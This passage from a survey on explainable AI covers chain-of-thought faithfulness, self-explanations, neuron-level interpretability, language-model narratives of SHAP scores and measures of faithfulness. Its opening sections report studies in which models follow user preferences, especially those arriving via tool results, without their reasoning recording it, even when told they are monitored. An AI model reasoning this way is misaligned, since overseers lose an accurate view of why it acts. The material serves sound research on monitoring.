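A model at work may have read the user's messages and notes before it answers, and these influences are unlike the hints in exam questions. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle refugees. Each question came with evidence of the user's leanings, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as an email thread. This evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as one the model uses to look something up.

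The researchers set a stricter standard than a mention. The reasoning had to record a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference. They combine this with how often answers follow the preference at all:

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision).

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning mentions this in 40% of those, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow it without the reasoning saying so. To limit coincidences, the count includes only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the cue.

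All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it from raw material. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in unrecorded adoption by at most 7 points. The evidence was worded identically in the message and the tool, which makes the effect of the tool convincing. An organisation that relies on written reasoning to supervise a model that reads email should therefore expect the reasoning to omit more than tests with hints in the user's message suggest.

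Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without any planted cue, though less often. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Conmy and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes argued coherently for "yes" to both questions, or for "no" to both. The rate reached 13% for one model in commercial use but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. These low rates are compatible with the results of the hint tests on the same two models, because the paired questions reveal unfaithful reasoning only when it produces a contradiction, and a model can give two consistent answers for reasons it never wrote down.

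A chain of thought may also contain steps that have no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important each step looks to a reader with how much it affects the answer. In 100 examples with a cue, the reasoning had about as many steps as without one, but far fewer of them affected the answer. This was true even in the 37 examples where the model would have given the cued answer anyway. A reader would have no way to tell that most of the reasoning had no effect.

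### What a reader can predict from it

A hint test examines one cause that the researchers chose. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) examine all the main concepts in a question, such as a patient's age or symptoms. They measure which concepts most affect the model's answer and compare these with the concepts its explanation mentions. The comparison shows how unfaithful an explanation is and in what way. They tested the method on three models and two sets of questions.

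Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that changing one concept at a time misses how concepts combine, and that edited medical records can describe patients who make no medical sense. They also argue that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because strong models fall for fewer hints. Their own test asks whether an explanation helps someone predict the model. A second language model, the predictor, sees a real record, the first model's answer and a similar real record that differs in at most two features. It predicts the first model's answer to the similar record, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

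gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The loan model shows why this is a reasonable test. Someone who reads "declined because high debt and a missed payment occurred together" can correctly predict that the lender would accept the applicant without the debt. If the explanation were "declined because of short job history", they would wrongly predict that the lender would accept the same applicant with a long job history.

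Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of records, the gain was between 11% and 37%. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about how models decide. Averaged over the models, the gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes records. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice. For one model with a gain of 36%, even a perfect predictor could have reached only 78%.

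Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from between 30% and 36%. They emphasise that the model's own explanation was consistently better, which suggests some privileged access to its own workings. But the other model's explanation provided around nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what a self-explanation offers is a sensible guess that any capable model could make from the case and the answer.

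The average also obscures bad cases. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It stayed on course and said its principle was not to actively intervene, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

The predictors here were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested people as well, before and after they saw the explanations. Mayne and colleagues report that the results were positive.

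Developers can train models to give better accounts of their own behaviour, though progress on one test may not carry over to another. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report in *Would this change your answer?* that one method improved results by 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints and by 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. They trained models on a wider range of cases, asking each model whether a specific edit to the prompt would change its behaviour. Those models improved on new prompts and on a hint test not used in training. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker, mixed results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that this kind of training optimises stand-ins for faithfulness.

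### Descriptions of what happens inside

Self-explanations may fail partly because a model can put only some of its processing into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a limited set of internal representations that a language model can report on and reason with, alongside much more automatic processing. Even the model best trained to explain itself would leave out anything that happens only in the automatic part. This would fit the earlier example, in which Claude said it carried the 1 but its internals added in another way.

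Another way to explain a language model's outputs is to study its weights and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes for each token. The result is either a short description of what a component responds to or contributes, or a circuit, which is a group of components and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. Researchers test a description by using it to predict when the component will be active, and by switching the component off to see what changes.

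The neuron, a single unit in one of the network's layers, is the obvious component to examine, but for several years most researchers thought it was the wrong one. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to unrelated things. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. These features are often easier to name, but they come from a stand-in for the model, as a surrogate's explanations do. The usual summary scores also often fail to distinguish features that a network has learned from patterns already present in one with random weights, a problem also found with saliency maps.

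Opinion shifted back towards neurons in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as learned features do, and they used neurons to trace circuits. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". From preliminary audits of one open model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A job that looks unrelated often grew out of the main one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" during training.

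Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one thing. Anthropic's researchers instead looked at what a neuron adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron whose inputs look unrelated but which adds the name "John" in both cases: one input concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and the other concerns the Gospel of John. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

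### How much the descriptions recover

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions that AI agents had written for the neurons of another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A language model that read a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This task was easier than it sounds because the comparison passages were random text, mostly unrelated to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that they considered repairable. The remaining 27% was due to detail that the description left out.

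They also found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the model's activations raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The model sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts, but one further part processes every token, and the test left that part unchanged. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the research group inneratom-ai (2026), calculates that the model needs about 12% of its active neurons when that part is included. The group then measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%.

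| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In each family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. A readable explanation takes more than readable components. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma had a perfect one-line description, a nearly complete account of a single token would run to 286,000 lines. A circuit includes only the neurons that bear on a particular question, but somebody has to select them, and the selection leaves out part of the model's behaviour, as a shorter surrogate does.

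Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools of this kind help people predict a model's behaviour. Their software looks for odd behaviour in ordinary use, edits the prompt and measures the effect over 30 responses. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". When called with 10 and 2, the function had a range of 2–11, but Gemma gave 2–9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, and in 1 of 30 after the software renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

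A predictor then judged whether an edit like this would change the behaviour, using either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of three tools that interpret activations: sparse autoencoders, a network that describes activations in free text, or a network that answers questions about them. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested. Replacing the predictor with models from other companies made no difference, and neither did an overnight attempt to optimise the prompts. The free-text descriptions usually mentioned both what was edited and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

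This negative result is serious because the same kinds of tools do help auditors find behaviour that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. However, the study only included tools that read activations without changing them. It also left out neuron descriptions, which have shown some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The descriptions also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that had undergone further training.

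### Prose written from scores

A language model can also explain a different model. It takes an existing explanation, such as a table of SHAP scores or a counterfactual, along with instructions about the reader, and writes a paragraph in plain language. This step doesn't use the opaque model, so the paragraph can be no more faithful to that model than the explanation it is based on.

Narratives written from SHAP output are much more readable than the raw output. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for clinical predictions, compares the two over 30 runs. On criteria meant to reflect what human readers value, the narratives scored 0.807 out of 1 and the raw output 0.558. On how well the explanation helps a reader make sense of the case, the scores were 0.793 and 0.270. The features mentioned in the narratives accounted for 94.2% of the total SHAP score, so they left out little of importance.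 But that figure reflects only whether a feature appears in the text, so a narrative that got the direction of every effect wrong could still score 94.2%.

The form of the underlying explanation also affects the narrative a language model writes. Castelhano (2025), in *Explainable AI*, had several language models write narratives about predictions concerning emergency patients and bank fraud. Those based on counterfactuals were more intuitive for making decisions, while those based on SHAP had more technical depth.

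A narrative written from SHAP scores is easier to check than a model's self-explanation, because it can be compared with the score table. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses one language model to extract each feature's rank, sign and value from the text. The system then compares these with the SHAP table, and a second component turns any mismatches into instructions for a rewrite. When a narrative contains several errors, these instructions can become long and repetitive.

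The most damaging mistake is to get the sign of a Shapley value wrong. Suppose an applicant with high debt, a missed payment and a long job history scores 80. Relative to the average score of 45 used earlier, the Shapley values are 17.5 for high debt, 22.5 for the missed payment and −5 for job history. A letter that lists "employment record" among the reasons for refusal is wrong, because job history counted in the applicant's favour.

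*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) finds that 86% of sign errors presented a favourable feature as a reason for an unfavourable decision. The explanations nearly always stated the predicted probability correctly, and 82% of ranking errors only changed the order of the top three features. More expensive language models made fewer errors.

The errors were systematic. In some cases the language model followed its prior associations instead of the table. In the German credit data, three values sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour: having no checking account, having no known savings, and having a credit history labelled "critical". These values produced 43% of the sign errors on that dataset. GPT-4o-mini put the checking account first whatever its actual rank. In other cases nothing in the prompt seemed to support the refusal, and the language model made up a reason. People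 in some groups have the misleading values more often than others, so they also receive more of the wrong explanations. A lender that must state its principal reasons accurately could breach that duty by sending a letter with a wrong explanation.

Comparing the letter with the table would catch these errors, but it would miss a case where the language model describes a Shapley value as the effect of removing a fact, because the figure itself matches the table.

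## Testing whether an explanation is accurate

An explanation usually can't be compared with the true reason for an opaque model's output, because nobody knows that reason. Researchers instead test what should follow if the explanation is accurate. For instance, if a missed payment raised an applicant's risk score, removing it should lower the score. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that found more than 400 measures of explanation quality.

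According to Shanklin and colleagues, a measure of faithfulness involves three choices: which changed inputs to compare with the original, which responses from the model count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They prove that three common measures (infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness) can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

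The basic test of a surrogate is fidelity, which is how often its outputs match the model's, or R² if the outputs are numbers. A surrogate with high fidelity closely reproduces the model's outputs, but it may use the wrong facts to do so. Suppose again that everyone with high debt in the lender's data rents, and nobody else does. The rule "decline anyone who rents and has missed a payment" then agrees with the loan model on every applicant in the data, although the model ignores renting. Only applicants who rent without high debt, or have high debt without renting, could reveal the mistake, and the lender's data has none.

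A surrogate's fit can also stay nearly the same while its explanation changes. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then rounded people's ages to the middle of an age band before the model received them. LIME's local R² barely changed, even when its attributions did.

### Infidelity: predicting the effect of a change

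Infidelity tests whether an attribution correctly predicts how much the output will change. For an attribution φ of a model f, it is

infidelity = E[ (φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ].

I is a change to the input, drawn at random from a set the tester chooses. The attribution implies that the output will fall by φ·I, and the actual fall is f(x) − f(x − I). Lower values are better.

The table applies this measure to three attributions for the refused loan applicant. In each case the tester changes facts from "yes" to "no".

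| Points for high debt, missed payment, short job history | One fact removed | All three removed | All seven combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: 30, 40, 10 | 66.7 | 0 | 57.1 |
| Effect of removing each fact alone: 40, 50, 10 | 0 | 400 | 114.3 |
| Linear fit weighted by closeness: 36, 46, 10 | 10.7 | 144 | 50.3 |

Each attribution scores best in one column, so the ranking depends on which changes the tester chooses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows that, in general, the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity is a least-squares fit to the tester's changes. The measure therefore favours methods that alter inputs in the same way as the test.

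### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and averages the model's output over all the steps:

deletion score = 1/(n + 1) × Σₖ f(x without its k highest-scored features), for k = 0 to n.

The deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and averages the model's output across the steps. If the explanation ranked the features correctly, the output should fall quickly and the average should be low. The insertion test starts from a baseline and adds features in the same order, so a high average is better.

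All three attributions in the table put the missed payment first, high debt second and job history last. The applicant's score falls from 90 to 40, 20 and 10, and the four scores average 40. The attributions tie because the test doesn't measure how many points they give each factor. An attribution with the same order would tie with them even if it gave the missed payment nearly all the points.

The result also depends on what replaces a deleted feature. An explanation that put job history ahead of debt would average 42.5, which is worse. But if the tester replaces deleted features with those of a person who has high debt and nothing else, deleting the debt changes nothing. The original order then averages 50 and the order with debt last averages 47.5, so the ranking reverses. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that rankings of attribution methods by deletion and insertion are highly sensitive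 to the choice of replacement.

Deletion can also create inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph full of grey holes. The model's output may then fall because the picture is unusual, not because the deleted part mattered. An explanation method can therefore score well by picking the pixels whose removal changes the output most, even if they mattered little to the original prediction.

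### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

For text, an explanation is often a set of words, R, taken from the input. Two measures from DeYoung and colleagues test it by keeping only those words or by deleting them. If s is the probability of the model's original answer,

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R).

Sufficiency should be low, because the chosen words should be enough to produce the answer. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the answer should weaken without them. The same tests work for the loan refusal if we count a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0.

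| Reasons given | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Short job history | 1 | 0 |
| High debt | 1 | 1 |
| High debt and a missed payment | 0 | 1 |
| All three facts | 0 | 1 |

"High debt" alone gets the best possible score for comprehensiveness and the worst possible score for sufficiency. Listing all three facts gets the best possible score for both, even though job history had no effect on the refusal. Because a team can improve its scores by listing more facts, it should compare only explanations of the same length.

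Repetition causes a different error. If a loan file mentions the missed payment twice, deleting one mention may leave the answer unchanged, so an explanation that correctly points to that mention would score zero for comprehensiveness. Deleting words also leaves broken sentences, which raise the same doubt as the grey holes in a photograph.

### Retraining without the features

Hooker and colleagues designed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with unrealistic inputs. The tester deletes the highest-scored features from all the data, trains a new model on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions:

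ROAR gain = accuracy after random deletion − accuracy after deleting the top features.

The new model was trained on data that contains the gaps, so they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. A large gain suggests that the explanation identified information the model needed.

But the test now concerns a different model. If the lender deletes high debt and retrains, the new model can use renting instead and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then give no credit to an explanation that correctly named high debt as a reason for the original model's output. The test also takes a lot of computing, since every deletion level needs a full training run, and an organisation that rents its model can't run it.

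### Models with a known answer

Researchers can test an explanation on a model they have built to behave in a known way. *XAI-Units* (2025) does this with handcrafted models, much as programmers use unit tests to check small pieces of code. Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always accompanies one answer. Once they confirm that the trained model relies on the shortcut, they check whether the explanation ranks it among the most important inputs.

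Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on artificial data. The images were bird silhouettes assembled from parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. Some of the birds used to train the model had missing parts, so removing a part did not produce an unfamiliar input. The researchers defined a part's true importance as how much the model's output fell when they removed that part. They also converted the birds' outlines into time series and made a table with three numerical inputs.

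The table below shows five of the methods. Similarity is the overlap between a method's scores and the true importances, where 1 is perfect. Separation is how well the scores distinguish relevant areas of the image from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance. RISE hides random parts of the input and scores each part by the model's average output when that part is visible.

| Method | Images: similarity | Images: separation | Time series: similarity | Tabular data: similarity |
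|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | not tested | 0.642 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.560 |

On the same images with the same true answers, LIME ranked last for similarity but first for separation. LIME and KernelSHAP divided each picture into segments that followed the edge of the bird, which kept importance off the background, but they failed to identify which parts of the bird mattered. The differences in image similarity were small compared with the variation between images, which had a standard deviation of about 0.43 for the gradient methods.

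The plain gradient scored almost perfectly on tabular data largely because of how the benchmark defines the true importance of an input. The researchers measured importance by lowering each input by one hundredth of its range, which is almost the same as measuring the gradient. Shapley values measure something different, so a method that calculated them perfectly could still score lower. KernelSHAP's sharp drop in score on time series may be partly due to its settings, because it treated each time step as a separate feature and used a small background set.

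When a test compares an explanation with a known answer, that answer is correct only under a particular definition of importance. An explanation method that works on small artificial models may also fail on a large one.

### Predicting the model on new inputs

An accurate explanation should help its reader predict what the model will do next. Mayne and colleagues measured this gain for language models by dividing the improvement in the reader's predictions by the largest improvement possible. The same measure works for any kind of explanation.

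Suppose a reader knows the refused applicant's score of 90 and the cut-off of 60, and has to predict the decisions for the other seven cases in the loan table. With the Shapley values, the reader would subtract 30 points for an applicant without high debt, get 60 and wrongly predict a refusal, but would get the other six cases right. A reader with no explanation who guessed "accept" every time would also get six right, so the gain from the Shapley values is zero. With the rule "the lender declines applicants who have both high debt and a missed payment", the reader would get all seven right, a gain of 100%.

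This test comes closest to what most recipients need, but readers can pass it without learning anything about how the model works. For example, the false rule about renting would predict every real applicant's decision correctly. Readers also draw on their own knowledge, so Mayne and colleagues compared each explanation with one written by an unrelated model. If nearly all the new cases have the same outcome, readers can do well by guessing, which leaves little room for an explanation to help.

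### When methods disagree

Many teams first doubt an explanation when a second method contradicts it. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Almost all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

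The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k.

Stricter versions also require each shared feature to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven facts, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for several defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

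On images, how closely two explanation methods agreed depended on whether they scored regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP both scored whole regions of a picture, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, was 0.001.

In a separate study, the researchers showed 25 people from industry and universities pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation better matched intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, which may not be faithful to the model. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested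 measuring fidelity. The sample was small, but these results suggest that testing faithfulness was not routine at the time.

Explanation methods still sometimes disagree. *XALIGN* (2026) compared TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on German credit records. The three showed similar patterns for the loan's duration and amount, but did not always agree on the direction or size of a feature's effect. The paper recommends investigating further wherever they differ.

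Attributions can differ without any of them being wrong. The three for the loan applicant have different numbers because they answer different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* suggests checking first whether the methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then whether they use the same baseline and treat missing features the same way, and finally whether more samples would make their results agree. Only disagreement that remains after these checks is a real conflict. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no attribution method can have every property people would reasonably want, so some conflict is unavoidable.

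Agreement isn't proof of accuracy either. Two methods that both run the model on unrealistic inputs can make the same mistake.

### Whether the rankings agree

Benchmark rankings of explanation methods change with the model and the measure, so they don't settle which method is best. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight image networks, using the same 1,000 photographs for each. One of their measures, the faithfulness estimate, compares the scores a method gives to features with how much the output changes when those features are removed. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. These are the results for six methods on a convolutional network and two vision transformers.

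| Method | ResNet50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | MaxViT-S (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.229 | 0.013 | −0.093 |
| RISE | 0.170 | 0.089 | 0.065 |
| Plain gradient | 0.138 | −0.050 | 0.307 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.107 | −0.034 | −0.328 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.035 | 0.016 | −0.056 |
| LIME | 0.015 | −0.051 | −0.162 |

A different method ranked first on each network, and the overall differences between methods were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of measures they tried (p = 0.055). With only eight networks, the study could have missed a real difference.

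Their other measure, faithfulness correlation, showed no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). The averages were all between −0.07 and 0.09, while results for single images typically varied by more than 0.2. The researchers used 20 trials per image instead of the software's default of 100, and each trial altered only 224 of about 50,000 pixels, so other settings might work better. But a team that used this test on a handful of images to pick the best method would be choosing largely by chance.

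The study also tested whether a map's brightest pixel fell within a box around the object. The methods' rankings on this test differed widely between networks, with an average correlation of only 0.35. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet50 and 0.55 on one of the newer transformers, where a random pixel would have scored about 0.6. The test is easy to pass because the boxes are large. When the researchers used the object's exact outline and counted all the map's brightness, no method they tested placed more than 60% of the brightness on the object. Both versions measure plausibility more than faithfulness, since a network may in fact rely on the background.

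Other comparisons had similar results. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites LATEC, a 2024 benchmark whose rankings of 17 methods were unreliable because its 20 measures conflicted with one another. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) found that on medical images, changing the brightness threshold for counting a pixel as highlighted can reverse the ranking of the methods.

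An explanation method may get a perfect score because the test had almost nothing to check. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares explanations across groups of models that predict about equally well. One of its checks applies only when two models' explanations name different top features. On wine-quality data, LIME named the same top feature for all 27 models in practically every case, so the check rarely applied and LIME's score of 1.00 is based on almost no evidence.

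Taken together, the benchmarks do not support a general ranking of methods, so a team has to test a method on its own model and data, with a measure that matches its claim. For a claim about a refusal, for example, the measure could be based on the decision. A developer can also build a model to mislead an explanation method, as researchers did with LIME.

### The least a team should report

Drawing on eleven surveys, *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) found that researchers often introduce a measure without stating which quality it is meant to capture, or report a result without the conditions under which it holds. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist that includes the output explained, the baseline, the number of samples, and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability. A team without time for the full checklist should at least report which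 test it ran, on which inputs, and how much the result varied over repeated runs.

Patel explained the model's predictions for the same 120 people several times with nothing changed, to measure how much the attributions varied by chance. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP at the settings used. After ages were rounded, KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than chance in all six conditions, but LIME's in only two. Without the repeated runs, a reader could have mistaken LIME's random variation for an effect of the rounding.

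A team also needs to repeat the test when it retrains the model. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a language model on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights from five random starting points, with and without an extra training penalty meant to reduce bias. The penalty did not change prediction accuracy, but it made the sufficiency of the SHAP explanations worse all five times.

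For the loan applicant, a short report could read: "We calculated Shapley values compared with an applicant who has none of the three facts. The infidelity was 57.1 over all seven combinations of removed facts, which is a typical error of 7.6 points. The calculation was exact, so the results do not vary between runs."

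## What makes an explanation simple enough to use

The three-sentence report on the loan applicant's Shapley values would suit an auditor, but most applicants couldn't use it. Although it is short, it relies on terms such as "infidelity" that few applicants know, and it doesn't tell them what would have got them the loan. How simple an explanation is depends partly on who reads it and what they need it for, which the usual measures leave out.

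### Counting features, rules and words

Researchers usually measure simplicity by counting parts of the explanation, such as the features in an attribution, the rules in a list, the words in a text or the questions on the longest path through a tree (its depth). Which count matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to understand a whole tree has to read every path, but an applicant tracing one decision follows only one. A count can also understate complexity. In TREPAN's trees, for example, a single question could combine several conditions.

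Description length measures different kinds of explanation on one scale. It is the number of bits, or yes/no choices, needed to write the explanation in an agreed code. If a lender records 30 facts about each applicant, there are 435 ways to choose two of them, so naming two facts takes log₂ 435 = 8.8 bits. Naming three takes 12 bits. Giving each of the three a score from 0 to 100 adds 6.7 bits per score, for a total of 32 bits.

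This code treats every fact alike. Naming six facts takes 19 bits and naming three takes 12, even if the six are everyday facts, such as age and income, and the three are financial ratios the applicant has never heard of. Many applicants would probably find the longer list easier to understand.

### Features that readers don't understand

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, tried to measure this difference between features. They asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about phone customers who might leave and one about health measurements that help predict smoking. They turned the average ratings into difficulty scores from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest). Software then picked the ten features most useful for prediction and kept the five with the lowest difficulty scores. The researchers compared the resulting models with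 models that used the five most useful features, regardless of difficulty.

| Model | Average cost: most useful features | Average cost: easier features | Prediction accuracy: most useful features | Prediction accuracy: easier features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone customers, decision tree | 2.15 | 1.84 | 74.56% | 73.08% |
| Phone customers, random forest | 2.06 | 1.76 | 75.05% | 75.26% |
| Smoking, decision tree | 2.56 | 2.20 | 76.05% | 75.57% |
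| Smoking, random forest | 2.56 | 2.20 | 75.70% | 75.49% |

Every model used five features, so they were all equally simple by feature count. In the smoking data, the method replaced triglycerides and two liver enzymes with waist size, fasting blood sugar and LDL cholesterol. The largest loss of accuracy was 1.5 percentage points. The method changes the model itself, so this loss is in the model's predictions, and only someone who can still train the model can use the method.

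The ratings are rough because only 54 of the 163 responses were usable, which left about 13 or 14 ratings per feature. The raters were also not the customers or patients who would receive the explanations. They found hearing in the left ear the hardest feature in the health data, probably because they didn't know its scale. "High debt" could cause the same trouble for a loan applicant who knows what debt is but not how much the lender considers high.

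Rossberg and colleagues have not yet tested whether people can use the new explanations better. They also leave open whether the number of difficult features matters more than whether there are any at all. It is reasonable to think that three unfamiliar features can be harder than six familiar ones, but this study does not show how many familiar features are as hard as one unfamiliar feature.

### What slows readers down

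In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that unfamiliar ideas slowed readers more than extra lines did. They wrote rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and kept 367 in total after excluding the rest, mainly for failing practice questions. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact would change the answer.

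The table shows the estimated extra time for each change to the rules, among people who answered correctly.

| Change to the explanation | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more item in each line's output | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more new concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| Defining concepts separately instead of spelling them out in the rule | 13.0 s | 7.9 s |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

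New concepts and separate definitions had statistically significant effects in both settings, but repetition did not in either. Going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24.

It is surprising that separate definitions slowed participants down, because naming a complicated condition makes the rule shorter. A lender could define "overstretched" as having high debt and a missed payment, and then write "we decline overstretched applicants". This rule has fewer conditions than the full one, but an applicant has to look up the definition. Participants in the experiments had no time to get used to the new concepts, so a caseworker who used the word every day might be faster with it.

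None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took longer over difficult rules instead of making more mistakes. An applicant skimming a letter might read just as quickly and make more mistakes. Participants' ratings of how easy the rules were to use mostly followed the response times, though being paid by the task gave them a reason to prefer quick ones.

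The type of question mattered at least as much as the form of the rules. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a changed fact would alter the answer than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Refused loan applicants face this kind of question when they try to work out from a lender's rules what to change. A counterfactual explanation gives them a change that would alter the decision, so they don't have to work it out from the rules.

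### Why this and not that

People already shorten explanations for each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research on how they do it, drawing on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and related fields. People rarely expect a complete list of causes. For example, one story about a fatal car accident contains more than 20 events and 30 causes in a few paragraphs, but people cite only a few of them when they explain the accident.

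The explanation people choose depends on what they are comparing the event with. According to Miller, people ask why something happened instead of something else. If someone asks why a program classified an insect as a fly and not a beetle, the answer has to give a difference between the two. Pointing out that the insect has six legs doesn't help, because beetles have six legs too.

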